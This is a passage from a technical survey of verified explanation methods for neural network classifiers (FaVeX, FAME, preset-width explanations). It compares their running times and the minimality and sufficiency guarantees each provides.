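The third change is that FaVeX starts its search for a counterexample from the point where the previous search ended and varies only the new feature. In the running example, suppose f3 is already free and the test of f2 found the counterexample (0.9, 0, 1). The algorithm keeps f2 and returns it to 0.8. To test f1, it can start from (0.9, 0.8, 1) and change only f1, which immediately gives the counterexample (0, 0.8, 1). If this quick search fails, the verifier still runs in full, so the shortcut cannot make the explanation wrong.

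The next table compares the times of three strategies, in seconds, averaged over 100 images for networks with two hidden layers. All three use the same verifier and pixel order, and produce explanations of the same size.

| Dataset | Neurons per layer | r | Pixels in explanation | One at a time (VeriX) | Blocks (VeriX+) | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 182.6 | 65.2 | 21.2 |
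| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.05 | 352.3 | 518.3 | 345.5 | 26.1 |
| MNIST | 50 | 0.2 | 82.7 | 243.4 | 146.5 | 48.2 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 0.1 | 287.0 | 688.2 | 476.6 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2/255 | 204.2 | 468.2 | 197.6 | 13.9 |

FaVeX was 3 to 16 times as fast as testing in blocks throughout. Most of the gain came from the new counterexample search. For the traffic-sign network with 50 neurons per layer, reusing cases reduced the time from 477 to 275 seconds, the new search then reduced it to 55, and switching to single pixels reduced it to 30.

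#### Explanations with unknown features

On larger networks, many checks reach their time limit. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort the features into those that are free, those that have a counterexample, and those that are unknown because the check ran out of time. In later checks they let the unknown features vary along with the free ones, whereas the usual definition keeps them fixed. This gives the verifier a larger set of inputs in which to find counterexamples.

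Fixing the unknown features and those with counterexamples still gives a sufficient explanation within r. But a counterexample now proves only that the explanation would fail if its feature and all the unknown ones were removed together. It no longer proves that the feature is necessary, because the unknown features may have changed too. If no check times out, the unknown group is empty and the result is an ordinary subset-minimal explanation.

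The team tested this on two convolutional networks for each of two datasets. The smaller design has about 24,600 ReLUs, and the larger has 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. Each check had a 60-second limit.

| Dataset | ReLUs | r | Pixels with a counterexample | Unknown pixels | Minutes | Minutes, usual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24,600 | 0.25 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 10 | 45 |
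| CIFAR-10 | 24,600 | 8/255 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 19 | 150 |
| MNIST | 230,000 | 0.25 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 74 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10 | 230,000 | 16/255 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 109 | 425 |

The usual definition produced no counterexamples on any of these networks. The new definition produced hundreds in a fraction of the time, and its explanations were less than 3% larger. However, the results for the larger networks are averages over only three images, and the MNIST explanations still fix 58% of the pixels.

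FaVeX's speed-ups are also smaller at this scale. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, FaVeX was only about 5% faster than testing one pixel at a time, and testing in blocks was slower than either. When an explanation contains most of the pixels, most blocks fail, wasting the time used to test them. Reusing cases did not help reliably, perhaps because, with so many neurons to choose from, a split that helps one check rarely helps the next.

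All four networks were specially trained to make their predictions stable under small changes to the input and easier to verify. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that explanations still take around an hour per image, even though these networks are small compared with those used in many real applications.

### FAME

FAME, from Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many features with a single calculation. For each class i other than the instance's class c, a verifier provides a linear upper bound on how far i's output can exceed c's. Let Bᵢ be the value of this bound at the instance. It has to be negative for the method to free anything. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to the bound by moving within r. Freeing a set A is safe if, for every other class i,

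Bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over the features j in A) ≤ 0

Each class thus has a budget of −Bᵢ, and each freed feature uses up part of it. Freeing as many features as possible is a knapsack problem. With two classes there is only one budget, so it is optimal to start with the features that use the least of it. With more classes the problem is NP-hard, and FAME uses a quick heuristic that always frees the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest.

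Suppose that two other classes have budgets of 10 and 20, and that three features have these costs:

| Feature | Cost to class 1 (budget 10) | Cost to class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The heuristic frees C and then A, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing B too would bring the first total to 12, so B stays fixed. In the experiments, one round of the heuristic left an average of at most about nine more features fixed than an exact solution did, and ran about 9 to 12 times as fast.

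The linear bounds are loose when every feature can vary at once. FAME therefore computes them for inputs in which at most m features vary, and frees at most m features. It then recomputes the bounds with the freed features varying, and repeats this with different values of m until it can free nothing more. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually with the same kind of bounds.

The result is sufficient within r, but minimal only relative to these bounds. To measure how far it is from truly minimal, Boumazouza and colleagues first look for counterexamples that prove some of the remaining features necessary. They then run VeriX+ on the rest and count how many it removes. The table gives average explanation sizes in pixels, with times in seconds in brackets, for four networks with only about 20 ReLUs each in their fully connected layers.

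| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ | Pixels in doubt before VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9) | 225.1 (8.8) | 224.4 (13.7) | 44.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7) | 122.1 (5.6) | 113.5 (33.8) | 104.1 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2) | 332.7 (5.3) | 332.7 (9.3) | 11.9 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0) | 322.4 (7.4) | 322.4 (138.1) | 219.6 |

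Boumazouza and colleagues report average distances from minimality of 44.21 and 104.09 for the two MNIST networks. These figures match the last column, so they appear to be upper limits on the distance. On average, VeriX+ removed fewer than one pixel from FAME's explanations for the first network and fewer than nine for the second, so the explanations were much closer to minimal than the reported distances suggest. FAME's explanations were larger than those from VeriX+ for the fully connected traffic-sign network, which contradicts the paper's claim that they were consistently smaller.

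A further test used a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, trained on CIFAR-10. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. With r = 2/255, a single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes on average. The complete method, which adds final tests of individual pixels, reportedly freed 241. This lower figure is unexpected because those tests can only free more pixels, but the two results may come from different selections of images. The experiment shows that FAME can produce provably sufficient explanations for such a network, but not how close they are to minimal.

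### Choosing the widths first

Another way to save time is to fix the range widths in advance. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous manuscript, gives every feature a preset half-width h, which can differ between features. The method then searches for a subset-minimal set of features such that the class cannot change while those features stay within h of the instance's values. The other features can take any value in their domains, so the method keeps the whole-domain guarantee.

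The algorithm first checks whether the class is constant when every feature stays within its preset range. If not, no explanation with these widths exists. Otherwise it runs the deletion algorithm, with ranges in place of fixed values. In the running example with h = 0.1, it can free f3, because the score with f1 at 0.8, f2 at 0.7 and f3 at 1 is still 0.3. It has to keep f1 and f2, which gives the rule

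if f1 is between 0.8 and 1 and f2 is between 0.7 and 0.9, the class is +

For n features this takes n + 1 checks, one more than computing an explanation with fixed values. Widening the ranges afterwards in small steps can take hundreds more. The reduction is smaller compared with Onestep, which solves at most 3n problems in total, although its optimisation problems can be harder than yes/no checks. The manuscript reports a much lower running time than the stepwise method but does not discuss Onestep.

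The ranges are generally not maximal. The rule above covers 4% of the domain, half as much as either of Onestep's rules for the same two features. But every feature in the explanation can vary in both directions, unless it reaches the end of its domain. In one of the manuscript's examples, on the glass data with h = 0.09, the stepwise method fixed the potassium measurement at a single value, while the preset rule let it vary. The manuscript reports that the preset rule covers 43% of the area of the stepwise rule. This figure may be based on the widths of the ranges. It cannot be a share of volume, because a rule with a fixed feature has no volume.

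Wider presets can also require more features. With h = 0.25, the running example needs all three, because freeing f3 would let the score fall to −0.15. With h above 0.35, no explanation exists. In the h = 0.25 case, fixing only f1 and f2 at the instance's values is sufficient, so the set of three is not minimal. This disproves the manuscript's claim that the features it finds always form an abductive explanation when fixed at those values.

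#### Groups of instances

The same method can produce one explanation for a group of instances with the same class, instead of searching separately for each member. It averages the group's feature values and checks that the classifier assigns the average to the group's class. It then sets each feature's half-width to a chosen multiple of that feature's standard deviation within the group, so features that vary more get wider ranges. Finally, it explains the average using these half-widths.

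The proof covers the inputs within these ranges, but the group's members may fall outside them. The manuscript's example with three MNIST digits sets the multiple to 0.3. If a feature follows a normal distribution, only about 24% of a large group lies within 0.3 standard deviations of the average, and a member must be within the range for every feature in the explanation. A larger multiple would include more members, but the wider ranges may require more features or rule out an explanation.

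### Which guarantees remain

All these methods prove sufficiency, but over different sets of inputs, and they differ in how much they prove about minimality.

| Method | Where free features can vary | Minimality of the feature set | Ranges for the named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onestep and Twostep | whole domain | proved | maximal up to the safety margin |
| Preset widths | whole domain | proved for those widths | chosen in advance, not maximal |
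| VeriX and VeriX+ | within r | proved if every check finishes | none |
| Merging neurons | within r | proved only with an exact final check | none |
| FaVeX with unknown features | within r | not proved unless every check finishes | none |
| FAME | within r | relative to its bounds, unless an exact verifier finishes the work | none |

No published method appears to compute maximal ranges for networks with thousands of ReLUs. One could widen each range by binary search, using a specialised verifier for each check. An explanation for the MNIST network with 230,000 ReLUs has about 457 pixels. With two ends per range and ten checks per end, widening would take about 9,100 checks, or more than six days per image if each check ran for its full 60 seconds. Any check that timed out could leave a range narrower than necessary. The guarantee would also hold only while every other pixel stayed within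 r of its original value. Removing that limit would loosen the bounds on the neurons and make each check harder.
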